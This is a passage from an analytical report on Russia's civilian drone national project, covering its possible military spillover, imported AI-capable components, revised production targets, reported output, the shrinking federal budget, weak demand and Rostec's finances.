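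Shared workshops and a register of specialists would also make sense for a purely civilian industry, and the Estonian service accordingly qualifies its conclusion with "likely". A record of the state moving people or equipment from a project centre to a weapons plant would make its case much stronger.

CSIS goes further and considers it "highly likely" that investment and progress in drones and AI will translate directly into military capability, because Russia has moved to a wartime economy and outsiders can see little of its classified programmes. The wartime economy is a good reason, since a government that says its army is short of drones has a strong incentive to use whatever civilian industry can offer. Secrecy explains why direct evidence might be missing, but it is not itself evidence, because a military programme that took little from the civilian one could be equally secret.

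The timing also limits how much the project can have contributed so far. Military deliveries rose more than tenfold in 2024, the project's first year, when it could hardly have trained many specialists or equipped many centres. The civilian drones themselves would add little even if the army took all of them, because the project's total of almost 46,000 equals about 3% of the military deliveries Putin reported for 2024 alone. Any substantial military benefit would have to come through components, skilled people and production equipment, and would probably appear later in the decade.

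### How much the war effort depends on Rostec

CSIS found that new Russian drones often start outside the formal defence industry. Its main example is the Molniya, which volunteers and civilian engineers first built in garages. The state paid for mass production after the drone had proved useful at the front. Sudoplatov, the company that took charge of serial production, is not one of Rostec's known holdings. Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with this kind of decentralised production.

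This leaves Rostec less central to invention than its size would suggest, but large manufacturers can still benefit from other people's designs. In August 2025 Kalashnikov formed a partnership with Project Archangel, a volunteer network that trains drone operators. Together they evaluate drones from independent developers and select some for larger-scale production. If this works, Kalashnikov gets designs it did not have to develop, and small teams get access to a factory. CSIS does not say how many designs have been selected or how many drones have been produced.

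CSIS also argues that AI integration works best in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more varied data and more chances to test their software. It contrasts ZALA with Kronshtadt, a private large-drone maker that relied on government contracts. Kronshtadt promised coordinated swarms, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded any, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

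ZALA's success would count in Rostec's favour if Rostec can claim a company linked to Kalashnikov as its own. But this is a broad conclusion to draw from a few case studies. Kronshtadt also suffered from debt, sanctions and the loss of an investor, any of which could explain its trouble. The Molniya came from volunteers working for the war effort, and CSIS does not identify the maker of the V2U, which it considers one of Russia's most advanced autonomous drones. ZALA's lead is also uncertain, because Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that a publicised Lancet strike on a naval drone looked more like the work of a human operator than of an autonomous system.

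### Imported components and localisation

Russian drones depend on foreign electronics whichever company assembles them. CSIS examined a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 electronic components recovered from Russian weapons and identified 705 drone components that could support AI functions: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors, or about 56% of the total. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9%.

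CSIS sorted the parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, not by where they were made or who sold them, so these shares do not mean that American companies supply Russia. It included any processor that could in theory run AI software, so not every part on the list actually runs it. The database covers Russian drones as a whole and has no separate result for Rostec, although one of the Nvidia computing modules in it came from a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

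The low Chinese share can be reconciled with the Ukrainian intelligence official's statement in The Kyiv Independent that Russian drone production depended heavily on Chinese components, because CSIS left out motors, batteries and airframes. Reuters' documents on the Garpiya describe a steady supply of Chinese engines. China is also the main route for Western parts. The Estonian service cites estimates that up to 80% of the sanctioned Western components Russia obtains arrive through China. Manufacturers sell chips in bulk to wholesalers, who resell them around the world, and Russian buyers use intermediaries to hide the final destination. The service concludes that sanctions have had only a limited effect on drone production.

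The origin of a finished module is therefore a poor test of localisation. Rostec's navigation modules and motor controllers may replace imported units, but a circuit board assembled in Russia can still carry an American processor. Rostec's new electric motors address a real dependency, though not the one CSIS measured. The closest overlap with CSIS's count is in sensors, because Rostec says it develops and makes optical matrices, the light-sensitive chips in cameras. It has not said how many it makes or which imports they replace. Processors are the larger problem, because they make up about two-thirds of the parts CSIS counted and none of Rostec's drone announcements so far includes a Russian substitute.

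A Rosatom project shows a similar difficulty with materials. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked plans for a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029. This would add about 28,000 airframes a year to the 36,000 or so that Ukraine thinks Russia can already make. The documents, obtained by Politico, list "import substitution of dual-use products" among the plant's goals. They are stronger evidence of dual-use planning than anything public about Rostec, because Rosatom's own papers put civilian-sounding localisation and defence supply in the same plan. Yet Politico had earlier reported that the existing plant received chemicals for making the fibre from a Chinese state company, so even airframes made in Russia may depend on imported chemicals.

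## How targets and reported results changed, 2024–2026

After the launch, officials gave new targets for Russian drone production ranging from about 30,000 to 157,000. The targets differ mainly because some are for a single year's output and others are totals for several years. The goal for 2030 has hardly changed.

### Targets after the launch

Denis Manturov, by then first deputy prime minister, told Putin in November 2024 that drone output would grow fivefold by 2030 and that Russia would reach 70% independence. He expected this to happen ahead of schedule, according to www1.ru's *Россия увеличит выпуск беспилотников в пять раз до 2030 года*. He gave no starting level. Russia made roughly 6,000 drones in 2023, and five times that is about 30,000, close to the project's original target of 32,500, so he was probably restating that target.

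Rosaviatsiya's figure looks far more ambitious. TASS's *Russian drone production expected to increase nine-fold by 2030* reports that Andrey Dobryakov, the regulator's deputy head, presented figures showing production rising from 17,600 drones in 2024 to 157,000 by 2030. TASS dates the presentation to 12 November but gives no year. It was probably 2024, because 157,000 matches the strategy the government adopted in 2023, and the industry ministry had proposed lower figures by November 2025. If so, the 17,600 was an estimate made seven weeks before the year ended.

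The 157,000 is almost certainly a running total, because the 2023 strategy called for 52,100 drones in 2023–2026 and 105,500 in 2027–2030, a total of 157,600. The ninefold growth would then come from comparing one year's output with eight years' output. The 17,600 could also be a running total that starts in 2023. If so, subtracting the 6,000 drones made in 2023 leaves about 11,600 for 2024.

In July 2025, industry minister Anton Alikhanov returned to yearly figures, forecasting a Russian market of more than 46,000 aircraft a year in 2030, with Russian models supplying over 70% (TASS, *Annual volume of drone market in Russia to be over 46,000*, 2025). Seventy per cent of 46,000 is 32,200, almost exactly the launch target. This probably also explains the 70% share promised at the launch, which was inconsistent with the strategy's much larger estimates of demand.

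In October 2025 the industry ministry published a draft strategy to replace the 2023 one. Interfax's *Industry and Trade Ministry proposes updated strategy for developing Russia's unmanned aviation* (2025) sets the two side by side. These are the baseline figures, in drones per period:

| Period | Russian output, 2023 strategy | Russian output, 2025 draft | Total market, 2023 strategy | Total market, 2025 draft |
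|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2026 | 52,100 | 45,410 | 372,700 | 399,005 |
| 2027–2030 | 105,500 | 93,371 | 684,500 | 631,323 |
| 2031–2035 | 177,700 | 228,564 | 989,500 | over 1,472,000 |

The draft cuts planned output by 11–13% up to 2030 and then raises it by 29%, so the ministry was postponing growth more than abandoning it. The draft is still consistent with the launch target. If output rose in equal steps from about 14,000 drones in 2027 to 32,500 in 2030, it would total roughly 93,400 over the four years.

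Some readers of the draft mistook its multi-year totals for yearly figures. www1.ru reported output of 240,000 drones "annually" in 2031–2035, but Interfax gives about that number for all five years combined. Interfax must be right, since otherwise yearly output would jump to about ten times the average of the previous four years. CSIS mentions a target of 130,000 large drones a year by 2030, which may be the same mistake. The totals for the draft's first two periods add up to about 139,000, which is only a rough match, and CSIS may have used another document. A target of 130,000 civilian drones a year is hard to believe, because it exceeds the draft's forecast for all of 2027–2030.

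Figures for the same period may not cover the same drones. The launch target excludes educational drones, and an earlier target excluded drones under one kilogram, but Manturov and Dobryakov are not known to have stated any exclusions for their figures. If educational drones counted, the 50,000 a year that Geoscan hoped to make would alone exceed Russia's 2030 target.

### What officials say Russia has produced

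In July 2025 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced at the Innoprom industrial fair that drone output was three times the planned volume. www1.ru's *Drone production in Russia tripled planned volumes* (2025) reports the claim but does not give the number of drones or the period covered. Mishustin credited state help for companies developing new models. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, quoted him as saying "including civilian ones", so the total could include military drones.

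Mishustin's claim that Russia had tripled its plan is hard to match to any civilian plan. The 2023 strategy's first period averages about 13,000 drones a year, so tripling it would have required about 39,000. Fifteen months later, Alikhanov gave a civilian total of only about 46,000 for the whole project. Mishustin may have been using a much lower internal plan or counting military production. Three months after his speech, the industry ministry proposed lower output targets.

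Alikhanov gave a more useful total, though it also lacks dates. On 2 October 2026 he told the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, that Russia had made about 46,000 civilian drones "during the implementation of the national project". The count presumably starts in January 2024, when the project began, but it could end in December 2025, the last full year, or around September 2026.

The choice of end date changes the result completely. If Russia made 17,600 of the drones in 2024, 28,400 remain. Should all of those belong to 2025, output grew by 61%. Spread over the 21 months from January 2025 to September 2026, they come to about 16,200 a year, slightly fewer than in 2024. The answer also depends on whether the 17,600 includes drones from 2023:

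| Output in 2024 | End of Alikhanov's count | Yearly output after 2024 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,600 | December 2025 | 28,400 | +61% |
| 17,600 | September 2026 | 16,200 | −8% |
| 11,600 | December 2025 | 34,400 | +197% |
| 11,600 | September 2026 | 19,700 | +69% |

The later end date is more believable because in October 2025 the ministry proposed an average of about 23,300 drones a year for 2027–2030, and it would have had little reason to set a target below what Russia was already making. Yearly output since 2024 has therefore probably been between 16,000 and 20,000 drones.

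Regional figures suggest growth within that range. Bashkortostan produced more than 9,000 drones in 2025, up from 4,000 in 2024 and above its plan of 6,000, according to www1.ru (2026). If all of these were civilian and national output had stayed flat, production in the rest of the country would have fallen by more than a third, which seems unlikely. However, the regional count may include military drones. The three enterprises leading the region's effort to reach 10,000 drones in 2026 are NPO Ufimets, Forpost and Integral Robotic Technologies, and do not include Rostec's Kumertau plant.

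Russia is doing well against the cumulative targets. Adding the 6,000 drones of 2023 to Alikhanov's 46,000 gives 52,000, almost exactly the original goal for 2023–2026 and well above the draft's 45,410. This assumes that his total and the strategy treat educational drones the same way.

The 2030 target is much further off. To reach it from 16,200 drones a year, output would have to double in four years, or grow by about 19% a year. Starting from 19,700, it would have to grow by about 13% a year.

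Progress on components is harder to measure. On 27 October 2026 Mishustin announced that the number of drone components in the official Russian register had risen by almost 80% in nine months, according to the business news agency ПРАЙМ. He didn't give the total, so the percentage doesn't show how many components were added. An entry also shows only that a part has qualified, not how many are made.

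ПРАЙМ says the register is open to Russian companies whose localisation the industry ministry has confirmed and which earn at least 40% of their revenue from drones. Diversified manufacturers could struggle to meet the revenue requirement. If it also applies to component makers, Rostec would probably have to register parts through specialised subsidiaries, because large holdings such as Ruselectronics sell many products besides drone electronics.

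### A smaller federal budget

The draft federal budget for 2027–2029 gives the project 103.3 billion roubles. That is about 34 billion a year, roughly a third of the annual average implied by the launch figure of 700 billion. According to ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект "Беспилотные авиационные системы" направят 103,3 млрд рублей* (2026), the allocation rises from 28 billion in 2027 to 32 billion in 2028 and 43.3 billion in 2029.

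The two totals may not cover the same money. The 103.3 billion is federal spending only. Belousov described the 700 billion as money the government planned to allocate, but did not say whether it included regional budgets or private investment. If it was all federal, the government would have to spend almost 600 billion over the project's other four years, or about 150 billion a year, which is more than five times the 2027 allocation. Either the launch figure included other sources or the government has cut the project severely.

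ПРАЙМ's breakdown by subproject shows where the federal money will go:

| Subproject | Planned for 2027–2029, billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Development, standardisation and serial production | 37.5 |
| Infrastructure, safety and certification | 24.5 |
| Demand | almost 10.5 |
| Advanced technology | 1.4 |
| Personnel | 0.27 |

These add up to about 74 billion, which leaves about 29 billion of the total unexplained. In October 2026 Alikhanov told a parliamentary committee that 49 billion would go to developing unmanned aviation, according to the state news agency РИА Новости. This is probably part of the 103.3 billion rather than an addition to it, since the allocations for serial production, demand and advanced technology also total about 49 billion.

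In 2023 the government planned to spend 49 billion roubles on the advanced technology subproject by 2030. The subproject now has 1.4 billion for three years, all of it in 2027. The work may have moved elsewhere, because Alikhanov listed research and the localisation of components among the uses of his 49 billion. If it has not, the government is cutting the part of the project that deals most directly with replacing imported technology.

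Funding for personnel will total 270 million roubles over three years, compared with 1 billion in 2026 alone. That is difficult to reconcile with the plan to train nearly a million specialists by 2030, unless schools and regions pay for most of the training.

### Weak demand

The 2023 strategy already described a market that depended heavily on the state. Interfax's *Russian govt approves UAV development strategy for period until 2035* (2023) puts public drone contracts between 2018 and 2022 at more than 13 billion roubles, with buyers including the emergencies ministry and the National Guard. The project was supposed to increase those orders. In 2023, Belousov spoke of about 92 billion roubles for 2024–2026, or about 31 billion a year.

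An industry ministry survey of state companies and government agencies found demand for just over 2,500 drones in 2026, worth more than 7 billion roubles, according to TASS's *Russia’s state demand for civilian UAV systems in 2026 worth 7 billion*. This is more than double the yearly average before 2023 but less than a quarter of what Belousov had planned. State customers would take only about one in seven of the drones Russia makes a year, so the rest must go to private buyers, schools or stockpiles.

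Antonina Levashenko, an analyst at the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research institute, thought demand was falling. In the institute's *Antonina Levashenko on development strategy of unmanned aircraft system* (2025), she cited companies' reports of lower revenue and surveys showing less income from both equipment and services. She saw the ministry's lower targets as an adjustment to what the budget and the market could support.

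Alikhanov says the industry is moving from supplying equipment to providing services. He valued the 2025 market at more than 26.5 billion roubles, according to ПРАЙМ. The ministry had earlier described a figure of over 26 billion as the market for drone services, which includes payments for crop-spraying and survey flights as well as aircraft sales. On that basis, a few thousand drones in constant use could generate more revenue than tens of thousands that rarely fly. The ministry linked the 26 billion to demand for only about 5,000 drones.

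It is hard to establish whether this market has grown, because the 2023 strategy implies two different starting points. It valued drones and services together at nearly 50 billion roubles in 2022, with services bringing in three-quarters of revenue. That implies about 37 billion for services, so the market would have shrunk by more than a quarter by 2025, even before inflation, which supports Levashenko. But the same strategy put the sector's yearly output at only 16–20 billion. Three-quarters of that is 12–15 billion, and the 2025 figure would be roughly double, which supports the minister.

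Some buyers may be waiting for better aircraft. Sergei Tolkachev, a professor at the government's Financial University, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta in September 2026 that customers' main request was longer flight time. Batteries keep a medium-sized drone in the air for only 30 to 60 minutes. Customers also want drones that can carry more, work in bad weather and return reliably despite interference. Farm drones have improved most visibly. Early models carried 10–15 litres of liquid, while newer Russian ones have 70-litre tanks and can spray up to 28 hectares an hour.

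### Flight bans, certification and infrastructure

Russian regions began banning drone flights in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so companies that buy drones may have trouble flying them. The government responded with experimental legal regimes, which let approved operators fly in certain areas under special rules. Drones made 120,022 flights under these regimes in 2025, almost six times as many as in 2024, according to www1.ru's *Over 120 thousand flights performed by civilian drones under EPR in 2025* (2026). They delivered goods, treated fields, watched for fires and searched for missing people.

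The growth is progress from a low base, but it works out at only about 330 flights a day nationwide. Alikhanov reported that all flights registered with Rosaviatsiya rose much less in 2025, by just over 20%. Some of the rapid growth under the special regimes may therefore have come from existing operators who moved to the new rules.

Levashenko also blamed slow certification and airspace clearance for holding back production. Rosaviatsiya issued only its third drone type certificate in 2024, while the strategy's goal was 22 certified systems by the end of 2026. She argued for a single law on unmanned aviation to replace the current mix of the Air Code, decrees and lesser rules. According to her figures, flight activity still grew by 30% between January and November 2024, and the number of official operators rose from 12 to 74.

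Plans for infrastructure appear to have become smaller. Dobryakov's presentation projected that the number of regions equipped for drone flights would rise from three to 89, every region by Moscow's count, including annexed parts of Ukraine. In August 2026 another deputy head of Rosaviatsiya, Andrey Potemkin, expected infrastructure in 35 regions by 2030, according to РИА Новости's *Инфраструктура для беспилотной авиации появится в 35 регионах к 2030 году* (2026). Potemkin may have meant a more complete set of facilities than Dobryakov did. If they meant the same thing, Rosaviatsiya has dropped about 60% of the regions from its plan. Companies that want to fly cargo between regions would be affected most, because they need equipment and permission at both ends.

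The research and production centres also appear to have started slowly. The 2023 strategy scheduled work on the network to begin that year, but seven regions did not receive their first reported grants until March 2025. Other regions may have built centres earlier with their own money. Dobryakov's presentation still described construction in 48 regions as a plan, and officials have not given a comparable count of centres in operation.

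The government may soon change its plans again. Ведомости's *Что войдет в нацстратегию развития автономных систем до 2036 года* (2026) describes a draft strategy that covers air, ground, water and space drones. Kommersant reported on 30 November 2026 that the draft had gone to the economy ministry for approval by other departments. If the new strategy sets joint targets for all four kinds, later results will be even harder to compare with the project's original target.

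### Rostec's results and finances

Mishustin has praised Rostec's drone work but has not given figures for it. At a meeting with Chemezov in May 2024, he singled out the corporation's progress on drones, according to the St Petersburg broadcaster Piter.tv. The national project was then four months old, so most of that progress must have come from earlier work, such as the BAS-200. The government also called for more spending on research and design.

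By July 2026 Rostec had little money of its own to start investment projects, Chemezov told Mishustin at another meeting, according to the government's transcript. He said this was because net profit had fallen by 42% in 2025, to 76.4 billion roubles, even though revenue had risen by 25%. On revenue of about 4.5 trillion roubles, that profit is a margin of 1.7%, down from roughly 3.7% the year before.

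The government's summary of the July meeting lists medicines, medical equipment, road machinery, cars, electric buses, engines, turbines and industrial robots among the civilian products discussed, but not drones. The list follows the word "including", so drones could have come up too, but the government evidently did not consider them a main subject.

Chemezov expected civilian revenue to grow by about 20% in 2026 but did not say how much of the increase would come from drones. Low profits make it harder for Rostec to pay for work that has no customer yet, such as converting its larger helicopters to fly without a pilot. Grants from the national project could help individual subsidiaries but are too small to change the corporation's priorities. The project's entire federal allocation for 2027 equals about 0.6% of Rostec's 2025 revenue.
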